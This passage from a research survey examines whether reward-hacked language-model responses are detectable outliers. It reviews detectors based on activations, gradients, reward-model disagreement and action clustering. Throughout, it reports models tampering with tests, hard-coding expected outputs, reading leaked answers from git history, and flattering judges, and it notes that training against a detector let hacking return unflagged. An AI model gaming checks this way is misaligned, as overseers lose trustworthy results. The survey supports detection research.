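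Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, studied a signal in the policy. For each token, they summed the absolute values of the numbers entering the policy's final layer and subtracted the same sum for the numbers leaving it. A response's energy loss is the average of this difference over all its tokens. Energy loss rose during reinforcement learning and tended to be especially high in hacked responses. Penalizing changes in energy loss during training reduced both the number of hacked responses that GPT-4 identified and the number of outliers in InfoRM's latent space.

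The energy-loss paper also used InfoRM to label hacked responses in a summarization task, because GPT-4 could not identify them precisely from simple instructions. This labeling assumes the link between outliers and hacking, so the summarization results cannot independently confirm it.

Miao and colleagues checked the labels against the judgement of two experts, who examined 200 responses for each task and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The experts agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of the dialogue responses and with InfoRM on 95% of the summaries. The agreement with GPT-4 supports its labels. But the experts used criteria similar to GPT-4's, so they tested how well GPT-4 applied the criteria, not whether the criteria capture reward hacking.

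The 95% figure is encouraging, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 200 summaries were hacked, which the paper does not report. If half were hacked, InfoRM's 10 errors would be an excellent result. If only 10 were hacked, a detector that never flagged anything would also be right 95% of the time.

### From trained policies to candidate pools

The reference distribution in these experiments comes from the SFT model, and the hacked responses come from a policy that training has moved away from that model. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model usually generates all the candidates, so the test would flag about five in a pool of 512 whether or not any were hacked.

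A hack that the SFT model produces fairly often, such as a padded answer, would be part of the reference distribution and might not look unusual.

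## Are hacked candidates unusual among samples from the same model?

In the experiments closest to this case, many of the wrong answers that win best-of-N are less typical of the policy than the correct answers they beat. Yu and colleagues subtract a measure of how unusual each answer is from its reward score, and this improves the selected answers. But the measure partly reflects whether an answer follows the required format, and subtracting it could help even if hacked responses don't form a separate group.

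### How caution works

Yu and colleagues call their method caution. It adds a second, smaller network, the predictor, to an existing reward model:

1. The policy answers a set of training problems. Nobody has to label the answers.
2. The first ten layers of the reward model turn each problem and answer into a set of features.
3. The predictor reads the same text and learns to output the same features.
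4. At selection time, the squared difference between the predicted and actual features is the candidate's prediction error, α.

The predictor should be accurate on text that resembles its training data and inaccurate on unfamiliar text. Caution selects the candidate with the highest value of

r − λα

where r is the reward score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both r and α are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the experiments, λ = 0 means choosing by reward alone and λ = 1 means choosing by typicality alone (the lowest α), so r presumably has a weight of 1 − λ.

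In the terms used here, caution is an outlier test whose reference distribution is the policy's own answers.

### Results with 512 candidates

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was OASST, from the OpenAssistant project. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N from 1 to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

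| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Typicality alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward model worked best. A random BigBench-Hard answer, which is what every method returns at N = 1, was right at most about 17% of the time. Choosing the most typical of 512 answers did better than that, but choosing the highest-scoring one did far worse.

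Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse on BigBench-Hard to superficial features that dominate the reward score when problems are much harder than those in the reward model's training data. The selected responses may also have often failed to state an answer in the form the grader expected. Many BigBench-Hard questions offer only a few possible answers, so guessing would get much more than 1.7% right.

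### Were the wrong winners outliers?

On GSM8K with N = 512, caution reduced the share of problems where the selected answer was wrong from 28.5% to 18.9%. A candidate can replace the one with the highest reward only if its prediction error is lower. So on at least 9.6% of problems, the wrong answer with the highest reward was less typical than the correct answer that replaced it.

Even so, some of those wrong winners may not have been outliers. Suppose λ is 0.8 and one candidate has a reward three standard deviations above average and an average prediction error. Its combined score is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. A second candidate with a reward one standard deviation above average and a prediction error one standard deviation below average scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. The first candidate loses even though its prediction error is not unusual.

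The laundry answer described earlier is a clearer case. It had the highest reward of 1,000 candidates, but caution moved it to 996th place, so at least 995 candidates must have had lower prediction errors. That makes it an outlier by this measure. A correct answer about the number of rodents in a pet shop rose from 976th place to first, so it must have been more typical than all 975 candidates with higher rewards.

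However, the instructions were to put the final answer after a marker of four hash signs. The rodent answer did this and the laundry answer did not, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why caution penalized the laundry answer. In two further examples, the high-reward answer is wrong and lacks the marker, while the correct answer that caution favors includes it. In one, a borrower repays a $100 loan after three months at 2% monthly interest. The high-reward answer treats the rate as annual, also makes an arithmetic error, and arrives at $105. In the other, someone sees 50 birds in total over two days, and the high-reward answer counts 50 for each day.

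Misreading an interest rate is a common mistake, so the reasoning in these answers may not be unusual. The missing marker could account for much of the prediction error. To check, one could add the marker to the wrong answers and recompute their errors, much like Kezendirane's counterfactual repair. One could also discard every candidate without the marker and then run ordinary best-of-N. If this filtering worked as well as caution, the wrong answers that won would be outliers mainly in their formatting.

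Caution can also make two kinds of error of its own, because α doesn't measure correctness:

- It penalizes correct answers that are unusual. In the earlier train example, candidate A gives the right answer with no working. If nearly all the policy's answers show their working, A could get a large penalty.
- It lets through wrong answers that are typical. Candidate D treats clock times as ordinary numbers. If the policy often makes this mistake, the predictor will have learned to expect it.

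The accuracy figures show that caution fixed more selections than it spoiled on these datasets, but not how often it did each. Comparing the prediction errors of correct and wrong candidates with similar reward scores would better show whether hacked candidates are outliers.

### The choice of features

Caution adapts random network distillation, an older method for making reinforcement learning agents explore. In that method, a predictor learns to imitate a network with random, fixed weights, and the agent gets a bonus for reaching states where the prediction error is high. Caution turns the bonus into a penalty and replaces the random network with the reward model's features.

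The replacement matters a great deal. Yu and colleagues compared the two versions on GSM8K at N = 512:

| λ | Reward-model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward alone) | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 (typicality alone) | 79.8% | 72.9% |

So the candidates that win by mistake look unusual in the reward model's features but much less so in random ones. As with InfoRM, whether hacked responses are outliers depends on the representation. With random features, selecting by typicality alone was never more than 77.0% accurate at any N. That includes N = 1, where selection is the same as picking a candidate at random, so a random candidate was right at most about 77% of the time. The most typical candidate in the reward model's features was right at least about 3 points more often.

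Reducing the predictor's error did not improve detection. A predictor that copied the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of a simpler one (0.127 against 0.242), but its accuracy at N = 512 was lower (80.2% against 82.2%). Yu and colleagues suggest that a predictor can become so good that it also reproduces the features of unusual responses.

### A theorem with no separate group

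Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting. Candidate responses are vectors of d numbers, drawn from a single normal distribution centered at zero. The true reward is a weighted sum that depends only on the part of the vector inside a smaller subspace, V. The reward model is also a weighted sum and agrees with the true reward inside V, but it also responds to directions outside V, which don't affect the true reward.

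Let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward among candidates and τ that of the reward model's error. The average true reward under best-of-N is then

σM × σ/√(σ² + τ²)

where M is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, or roughly √(2 ln N) when N is large. The first factor, σM, is the best result that any selection method could achieve. If σ and τ are both 1 and N is 512, the best possible average is 3.04, and best-of-N gets 2.15.

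In this setting, the prediction error approximates a response's distance from V. With a suitable λ, the shortfall from the best possible result stays below a fixed limit however large N becomes. In the example, if there is only one direction outside V and λ = 1, caution gets at least about 2.8. (This uses the formula r − λα as written, with the distance itself as α.)

The theorem shows that caution can help even when overrated candidates don't form a separate cluster. In its setting, all the candidates come from one bell-shaped distribution, and the overrated ones are those that lie further out in a harmful direction.

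The theorem does not model the decline seen on GSM8K, because in its setting best-of-N keeps improving as N grows, only more slowly than it should. It also assumes that the predictor's training data all lie inside V while the candidates also vary outside it, whereas in the experiments both came from the same policy. A linear predictor trained on the policy's own responses would learn the directions outside V too, and the penalty would vanish. The practical method must therefore rely on the predictor learning rare patterns less well than common ones. The theorem also assumes a random target network, which was the weaker version in the experiments.

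### Disagreement among reward models

Another way to find unusual responses is to score each one with several reward models and compare the scores. Reward models trained on the same data should agree on responses similar to that data and may disagree on others. This method looks for responses that are unusual relative to the reward models' training data rather than the policy's usual output.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this on best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates. They trained groups of five reward models on the same preferences but with different random seeds, and used a larger reward model as the true reward. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

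Suppose five reward models give a hacked response scores of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all give a genuine response 1.5. The hacked response ranks higher by average score (1.8 to 1.5), but the genuine one ranks higher by minimum score (1.5 to 1) and by the average minus half the variance (1.5 to 0.52).

Coste and colleagues made the preference data more realistic by reversing 25% of the labels. With small reward models, the true reward then declined at large N under the average but not under the two more cautious rules. All three rules still ended with a true reward well above that of a typical single reward model.

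Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and got less encouraging results. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five separate pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different responses among 16 candidates more than half the time. On a summarization task, summaries selected by averaging the scores of five such models beat the policy's ordinary summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those selected by a typical single reward model.

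But the ensembles of reward models could not prevent hacks that all their members rewarded. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, summaries roughly doubled in length, and about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way when responses are far from their training data, so agreement among the models doesn't show that a response is close to that data.

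If each reward model's score is the sum of the true reward, a bias b that all the models share and an independent error, averaging many models removes the independent errors but leaves b. Disagreement among the models depends only on the independent errors, so it contains no information about b. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result, in which an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that is best for the biased average.

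Only the proportion of answers with lists was unusual. A single such answer would not look like an outlier, since lists were an ordinary format in the preference data.

### Responses found by deliberate search

Disagreement between reward models works much better for finding degenerate responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write responses that one reward model scores above the average for ordinary responses and a second scores very low. They found a different weakness in each of the three leading reward models they attacked. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. In 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively, the attack produced a response that scored higher but that human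 judges considered worse.

Bukharin and colleagues then compared disagreement with quality in a simulated setting where they knew the true reward. Among the attacking policy's responses, the correlation was −0.70, so greater disagreement strongly predicted lower quality. Among the ordinary policy's responses, it was only −0.05. The design accounts for part of the stronger correlation, because the attack selects for responses to which the second reward model gives low scores, and that model was trained to imitate the true reward.

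The −0.05 figure is more relevant to best-of-N, which draws its candidates from an ordinary policy. It suggests that disagreement barely predicts the quality of a typical candidate. But the figure covers all the responses, while best-of-N depends on the few with the highest scores. Disagreement could still predict quality among those few, which would explain why it helped Coste and colleagues.

Ordinary optimization rarely finds the kind of response these attacks produce. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times as long as useful, only about 3% of its responses on the training prompts scored above average despite being among the worst in true quality, compared with 93% for the attack. Most of the others were good responses with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. A pool of a few hundred candidates from an unaltered policy would probably contain even fewer degenerate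 hacks.

### Limiting departure from the policy

Inference-time pessimism protects against hacked responses without trying to identify them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, choose response y with probability

π(y) × max(0, (r(y) − c)/β)

where π(y) is its probability under the policy and β sets the level of caution. The threshold c is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below c are never selected, and above c the odds rise in a straight line with the score. This rule gives the highest average proxy reward after subtracting β times the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance from the policy that heavily penalizes making rare responses much more common.

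In the earlier example, the top 0.1% of responses are hacked, and every other response has a true reward equal to its score quantile. If the rule uses those quantiles as scores and β is 0.01, c is about 0.86. The rule then makes no response more than about 14 times as likely as it is under the policy, so the chance of selecting a hack is about 1.4%, compared with 40% for best-of-N at N = 512. The rule's average true reward is about 0.94, which matches the best that best-of-N achieves at any N and doesn't fall as the number of candidates grows.

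The rule uses only the responses' scores, so it gives the same protection even if hacked responses look exactly like good ones. Its success is therefore not evidence that hacked responses are unusual in any way other than their scores. The rule also limits excellent responses as much as hacked ones. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on GSM8K, compared with a random response from the policy, for two policies and two reward models.

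| Policy and reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini, ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B, OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B, ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism helped with the weaker reward model, OASST, but reduced accuracy somewhat with the stronger one. The comparison favors pessimism because Huang and colleagues report the best β for each case but use a fixed, very large N for best-of-N. Yu and colleagues compared pessimism and caution directly on GSM8K and found that caution limited the decline better, and that combining the two was about as stable as caution alone.

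Huang and colleagues also used four reward models to score the same set of about 20,000 responses from one policy to a single GSM8K problem, and plotted the scores of correct and wrong answers separately. With ARMO-RM, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring correct one, so best-of-N with enough candidates would always return a correct answer. ARMO-RM separated correct from wrong answers much better than the other three did. This is only one problem, but it illustrates that a wrong answer can successfully hack one reward model and be harmless with another, regardless of how typical it is for the policy.

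## Do hacked responses cluster in the activations or gradients of the language model?

Hacked responses are often separable from honest ones in the language model's activations, but there is little evidence that they form a cluster there. Several detectors reached an AUC above 0.95. Two papers grouped responses or passages without labels and found groups rich in hacks, but in both cases the researchers chose the number of groups in advance.

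Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token. The policy's activations could reveal more than a reward model's representation because they reflect how the policy produced an answer as well as how the answer reads. This helps only if the policy computes something different when it hacks. A policy that copies a leaked answer probably does. But in best-of-N sampling with a learned reward model, the policy may write a padded answer just as it writes any other, in which case the error is entirely in the reward model. Most of the experiments below use mathematics or code, and policies that researchers trained or prompted to hack, so they are a favorable case for finding a difference in activations.

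### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied hacks that are hard to see in the text (this is a different team from the authors of the survey). Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

1. It picks the five layers where the activations change most from the layer before.
2. It adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to each of these layers and leaves the model's own weights alone.
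3. For each response, it computes a gradient, the direction in which the adapter weights would have to move to make that response more likely given the prompt.
4. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving distances, and rescales the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
5. K-means divides the fingerprints into two groups.
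6. GPT-5.3 reads the 16 responses nearest the center of each group. The group with more honest examples becomes the honest group, and the other becomes the hacked group.

Two responses have similar fingerprints if training on either would change the adapters in much the same way. GRIFT uses these fingerprints to group responses without labels, so it needs only 32 labeled responses to name the groups.

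Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on three tasks. In the mathematics task (BigMath), the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, and the programming task had a similar leak. The third task, AR-LSAT, had no planted loophole, but its logic questions are multiple-choice, so a model could get the reward by guessing.

For mathematics and code, the true labels came from a counterfactual test in which the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. If the model still got the problem right, they labelled the response honest. If the model got it right only with the correct hint, they labelled the response hacked. These labels don't depend on the fingerprints, so testing the fingerprints against them isn't circular. For the logic questions, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound, so a response labelled a hack could be an honest attempt that contained a mistake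 but happened to reach the right letter.

Wang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of target responses that the detector flags). GRIFT scored around 80% on logic and code, and the next-best method, TRACE, scored around 60%. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at various points and checks whether the model can already give the rewarded answer. A language model that read the reasoning to look for hacks scored about 40% on logic and 10% on code.

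The F1 scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the base rate. If a fraction π of responses is positive, a detector that flags every response has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). By step 300 of training on the programming task, 81% of responses were hacked, so flagging every response would give an F1 of about 90% if hacked responses are the positive class. The paper doesn't say which class is positive.

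The makeup of the two groups is more informative. In the programming task, the counterfactual test labelled 55% to 59% of the honest group as honest, compared with 9% to 10% of the hacked group. In mathematics, the figures were about 81% and 35% early in training. So the fingerprints contain information about hacking, but over 40% of the "honest" group in the programming task was hacked. GPT-5.3 had labelled at least 94% of that group's central examples as honest, either because it missed hacks or because the center of the group contained proportionally fewer hacks than the rest.

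### Other representations of the same responses

Wang and colleagues also tried simpler representations on the mathematics task. The table shows the F1 scores at four points in training.

| Method | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Clusters of activations | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
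| Linear classifier on activations | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

By step 20, 92% of responses were hacked, and all the clustering methods failed because k-means tends to split a large majority instead of isolating a small minority. In a best-of-N pool, the hacked responses would usually be the small minority.

Surprisingly, the linear classifier was trained on labels but did worse than clustering until the clustering methods failed. The boundary between two k-means groups is flat, so k-means with two groups is a linear classifier. If both methods used the same activations, some linear classifier must score at least 0.65 at step 5. The trained one probably overfitted or had too few examples, so its score is not good evidence that activations lack the information needed to detect hacking. Linear classifiers did much better in later papers.

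### Were the two groups found or imposed?

K-means would have returned two groups whether or not there was a gap between them, so GRIFT's success does not show that a gap exists. Wang and colleagues compared clustering methods on the mathematics task at step 10. K-means scored 0.75 with two groups, 0.72 with three and 0.63 with four, while a mixture model with four components scored 0.76. HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN, scored 0.57, as did two other methods. All three methods may have put nearly every response in one group.

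HDBSCAN is the closest of these methods to a test for a real cluster. Its poor result suggests there was no clear gap between groups, though density-based methods can miss a gap in high-dimensional data. A t-SNE plot of the logic task showed roughly two groups at step 10 and three at step 25, but such plots can exaggerate clusters. A better check would be to fit k-means with two clusters on some of the responses, project the others onto the line between the two centers, and run a dip test on their positions.

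The groups might also reflect problem difficulty. The counterfactual test labels a response honest only if the model can succeed despite a wrong hint, so hacked responses come mainly from harder problems. Hacked and honest responses did not clearly differ in length, but difficulty could affect the gradients in other ways. Candidates in a best-of-N pool all answer the same prompt, so difficulty wouldn't help to tell hacked candidates from honest ones.

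### Gains from filtering training data

GRIFT's groups were still useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new responses, and kept those with correct final answers. They filtered out suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows accuracy on test problems. For mathematics and code, an answer counted as correct only if it passed the counterfactual test.

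| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued reinforcement learning, no filter | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Model before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning on a random subset | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on data filtered by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on data filtered by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

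In mathematics, 88% of the responses that GRIFT kept passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE. Filtering only requires the kept data to be cleaner on average, so this gain doesn't depend on a gap between hacked and non-hacked responses.

### Hacked and honest answers to the same problem

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the difficulty problem by comparing hacked and honest attempts at the same programming problem. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B, which had up to three turns to write code and see test results. The model could edit the tests in one setting but only read them in the other. The prompts encouraged shortcuts. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts from the final files, and simple rules labelled the rest. A human annotator checked 305 attempts and agreed with 97% of the labels.

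The four kinds of shortcut were tampering with tests, hard-coding the expected outputs, adding special cases for the visible inputs, and bypassing the evaluation. These are more varied than a single planted loophole, although the model could only act through two files.

The main activation detector gives each token a score based on two layers and averages the eight highest scores. The table shows its AUC, averaged over new problems, alongside the AUCs of detectors that use only the final files.

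| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the files | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| 22 simple features of the files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations and file features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

These results show that hacked responses can be separated from other responses, but Jiang and colleagues did not look for clusters. The simple features did almost as well as the activations because most of these hacks are visible in the code. For example, a program that prints the expected outputs contains them as literal text. So the high AUC is not evidence that the activations contain a sign of hacking that the code lacks.

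The most relevant comparison for best-of-N is among only the programs that passed the visible tests, since they all got the same score. With read-only tests, the activation detector had an AUC of 0.993 among these programs. With editable tests, it was 0.906, but only 17 problems had both hacked and honest passes.

Jiang and colleagues also sampled 32 attempts at each of 125 problems with a neutral prompt and read-only tests, which is close to an ordinary candidate pool. Only 37 of the 4,000 attempts were hacks. At a cut-off set on the earlier data, the same detector flagged 73% of the hacks and 0.1% of the other attempts, or about 27 hacks and 4 false alarms. All the hacks came from 10 problems, about four per problem, so clustering a single pool would have had few or, in most cases, no hacks to group. When the neutral prompt allowed the model to edit the tests, 19.5% of attempts were hacks.

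Another result is evidence against hacks forming a single natural group. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors only on shortcuts that had fooled the tests, the detectors were poor at recognizing shortcut attempts in general. With editable tests, their AUCs for attempts ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. Most were below 0.5, so those detectors tended to rank attempts below honest work. If successful and failed shortcuts formed one tight cluster, a detector trained on the successful ones would probably have recognized the failed ones too.

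### A direction for shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for hacking along a direction that they defined without examples of hacked code. They wrote pairs of similar sentences, one about taking a shortcut and one about doing the job properly. In one pair, a worker closes support tickets to raise a metric in the first sentence and fixes the underlying problems in the second. They averaged the difference in activations across 60 pairs to get a "shortcut direction", and measured how far each programming response lay along it.

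The programming task had one planted loophole, which let the model rewrite the function that tested its code. As reinforcement learning increased the rate of hacking, the average shortcut score also rose. The score distinguished hacked from other responses with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57. A general change in writing style is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

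Wu and Tang describe the hacked responses' scores as shifted upward, which separates them from the other scores but does not necessarily create a second peak. If both groups had normally distributed scores with the same spread, an AUC of 0.97 would put their averages about 2.7 standard deviations apart. By Ray and Lindsay's formula, the combined scores would then have two peaks only if the smaller group made up at least about 32% of responses. Most candidate pools would contain too few hacks to produce two peaks.

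Wu and Tang also reduced the reward for responses with high shortcut scores during training. The share of hacked responses after training fell from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama-3.2-3B.

*U-Space* (2026) takes a similar approach to hacks in prose, using 100 pairs, each with a hacked and a genuine response to the same task. One hacked response, for example, praises its own clarity to the judge. In three language models, the average difference over 70 of the pairs gave a direction that separated hacked from genuine responses in held-out pairs, and also for methods of cheating that were not among the 70. It worked least well on hacks that looked like ordinary text, such as plausible but invented citations and excessive politeness, which are also the hacks most likely to fool a learned reward model. Like Wu and Tang's result, this is evidence that hacked responses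 can be separated from genuine ones, but not that they form a cluster.

### Labels for the model instead of the response

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one version of a model on examples of reward hacking in everyday tasks and another on ordinary instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained a linear classifier to tell from these features which version had produced each token. Their monitor averaged the classifier's predictions over the response.

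They tested the monitor on versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data containing 5% to 90% hacking examples. The monitor's F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgement of the answers. Its average score tended to rise with the share of hacking examples, though less clearly for Qwen. During step-by-step reasoning, the scores started high and fell in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen.

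All the examples came from one dataset, though the hacks did not come from one planted loophole. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the training responses were also labeled by which version of the model wrote them, not by whether they hacked. An honest answer from the hacking version was labeled as hacked. The classifier may therefore have learned, in part, differences in subject or style between the two fine-tuning datasets, although its agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it also learned something about hacking. This is again evidence of separability, but it is weaker than evidence from comparing responses from the same model.

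### A detector built before the model learned to hack

Most of these detectors learned from a model that already hacked. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built one before the model began hacking, in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. Their method, Representational Effective Theory (RET), summarizes the activations up to each token in 128 numbers, called a macrostate. An encoder learns to produce macrostates that let a second network predict the next macrostate.

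The starting model, GPT-OSS-20B, hacked in only 5 of 1,995 responses. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 1,035 synthetic pieces of reasoning and code, using an exploit in about half of them. In the rest, it considered and rejected an exploit or simply solved the problem. The encoder was trained on GPT-OSS-20B's activations on these texts. One of the 128 numbers was trained as a hacking score, using labels that marked the hacking passages.

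Ustaomeroglu and Qu then applied this detector, unchanged, to a version of the model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. Of its 553 test responses, 278 were hacked. The AUC was 0.995 for single tokens and 0.997 for whole responses. The detector flagged all 278 hacked responses and 14 of the 275 others. Ten of those 14 contained passages about hacking, including one that planned an exploit but ended before giving an answer. They set the cut-off after looking at some of this version's outputs, so the error counts may be slightly too low, but the AUC does not depend on a cut-off.

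This is strong evidence that hacking is separable, and that the detector generalized from synthetic text to real hacks and from one version of the model to the next. But the test was easy in some ways. The prompt listed three exploits with an instruction not to use them, so the model often wrote about them openly in its reasoning. The token-level AUC also excludes passages where the model only considers hacking, which are probably the hardest to classify.

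Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the supervised detector to prevent hacking. When the score was high, they shifted the activations to lower it. On 64 problems, detected hacking fell from 37.5% to zero and the number of honest solutions that passed the tests rose from 12 to 14, but more responses ended without an answer. In a separate experiment, they reduced the reward for flagged text during reinforcement learning. This kept hacking near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, although a simpler linear detector worked about as well. Training the model directly to lower the detector's score was less reliable. Hacking returned in most runs, and the detector stopped flagging known hacks at its original cut-off.

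### Clusters of passages within a response

The clusters in this paper come from a separate encoder trained only to predict the next macrostate, without hacking labels. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran it on the updated model's responses, divided the macrostates into 64 clusters with k-means, and merged these into 12 groups. Each macrostate belongs to one token, so the clusters group single positions within responses, not whole responses.

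They then used labels to pick out the groups in which most labelled tokens were hacking. On test responses, these groups contained 93.3% of all hacking tokens. Of the labelled tokens in these groups, 72.0% were hacking, compared with about 8% of labelled tokens overall. One group mixed planning an exploit with legitimate concerns about output format.

On average, the macrostates also moved towards the hack-associated clusters before the first token labelled as hacking. This shift remained among the 205 responses with at least 400 tokens before that point. It could mean the activations change before the text does. But the earlier text sometimes already discussed an exploit without committing to it, which could explain at least part of the shift.

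These clusters show that structure learned without labels can correspond closely to hacking. They don't show that a gap surrounds the hacking passages, because dividing a continuous range finely enough also produces nearly pure groups. In the earlier padding example, padding was spread evenly from 0 to 40%, and responses above 30% counted as hacked. Cutting that range into 64 equal parts would give 16 groups containing only hacked responses, even though the range has no gap. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test the unsupervised clusters as a detector, so the AUC of 0.995 applies only to the version trained with labels.

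## Is there one kind of hacked response or many?

There are probably many kinds of hacked response. In coding tasks, different hacks form separate groups, and a reward model that gives one kind of hack a low score often gives another a high score. But many hacks share features, such as looking strange, so one detector can recognize several kinds. Hacks that vary by degree, such as padding and flattery, may have no clear boundary with genuine responses. Experiments with a single planted loophole can't show how many kinds there are, so this section relies on work that compares several.

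### Groups of actions among coding agents

The most direct evidence for several groups of hacked responses comes from *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), which presents a tool that helps people find misbehavior by AI agents without knowing what to look for. The tool needs at least two sets of runs, such as two models on the same benchmark.

1. It splits each run into actions, such as reading a file or running a command.
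2. A language model summarizes what the agent did and why, leaving out file names and other details. The same kind of action in two projects should get nearly the same summary.
3. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector, and t-SNE places the vectors on a two-dimensional map.
4. For each point p on the map, Hodoscope computes

Δ(p) = density of the target group at p − average density of the other groups at p

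5. It highlights the areas where Δ is high, and a person reads some of the actions there and decides whether they are hacks.

ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared about 26,000 actions by GPT-5 on these tasks with about 7,000 on the original, solvable versions. Several clusters appeared only on the impossible tasks. In one, the agent changed what the tests checked, and in another, it added special cases to the program. In a third, it stored extra information to satisfy a test, for example by making a function remember earlier calls so that it could give the odd answer a test required for a repeated input. Zhong and colleagues conclude that there was no single "cheating" cluster.

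They also found a cluster in iQuest-Coder's runs on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software. An outdated setup had left future versions of the code in the project's history, so the agent could look up the fix with the command "git log". Only 79 of its 4,006 actions used this command, but they formed a visible cluster on the map.

Commit0, a benchmark where agents rewrite deleted code, had a similar leak that was previously unknown. After the maintainers removed the old history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so there were probably 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, a convincing drop, but the others lost only two each, which could partly be chance.

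These clusters group actions by type, which isn't quite the same as grouping hacks. Programmers often read a project's history for good reasons. When Zhong and colleagues showed one of the "git log" actions to Claude Opus 4.6, it described the action as routine and recognized the problem only after they explained the exploit. The same command would probably be in the same cluster even if the history contained no answers.

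The summaries also help create the clusters, because they are written to make similar actions look alike. Without them, the first exploit on SWE-bench came 31st in the review order on average, about the same as in a random order. The map is also made with t-SNE, which can exaggerate gaps. So Hodoscope shows that hacks fall into several recognizable types of action, but not that each type is clearly separated from other actions in the original data.

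### What a comparison group adds

Hodoscope can also rank actions for review, favoring those with a high Δ that are far from actions already on the list. The table shows the average position of the first confirmed exploit under this and other methods.

| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparison groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
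| HDBSCAN with comparison groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

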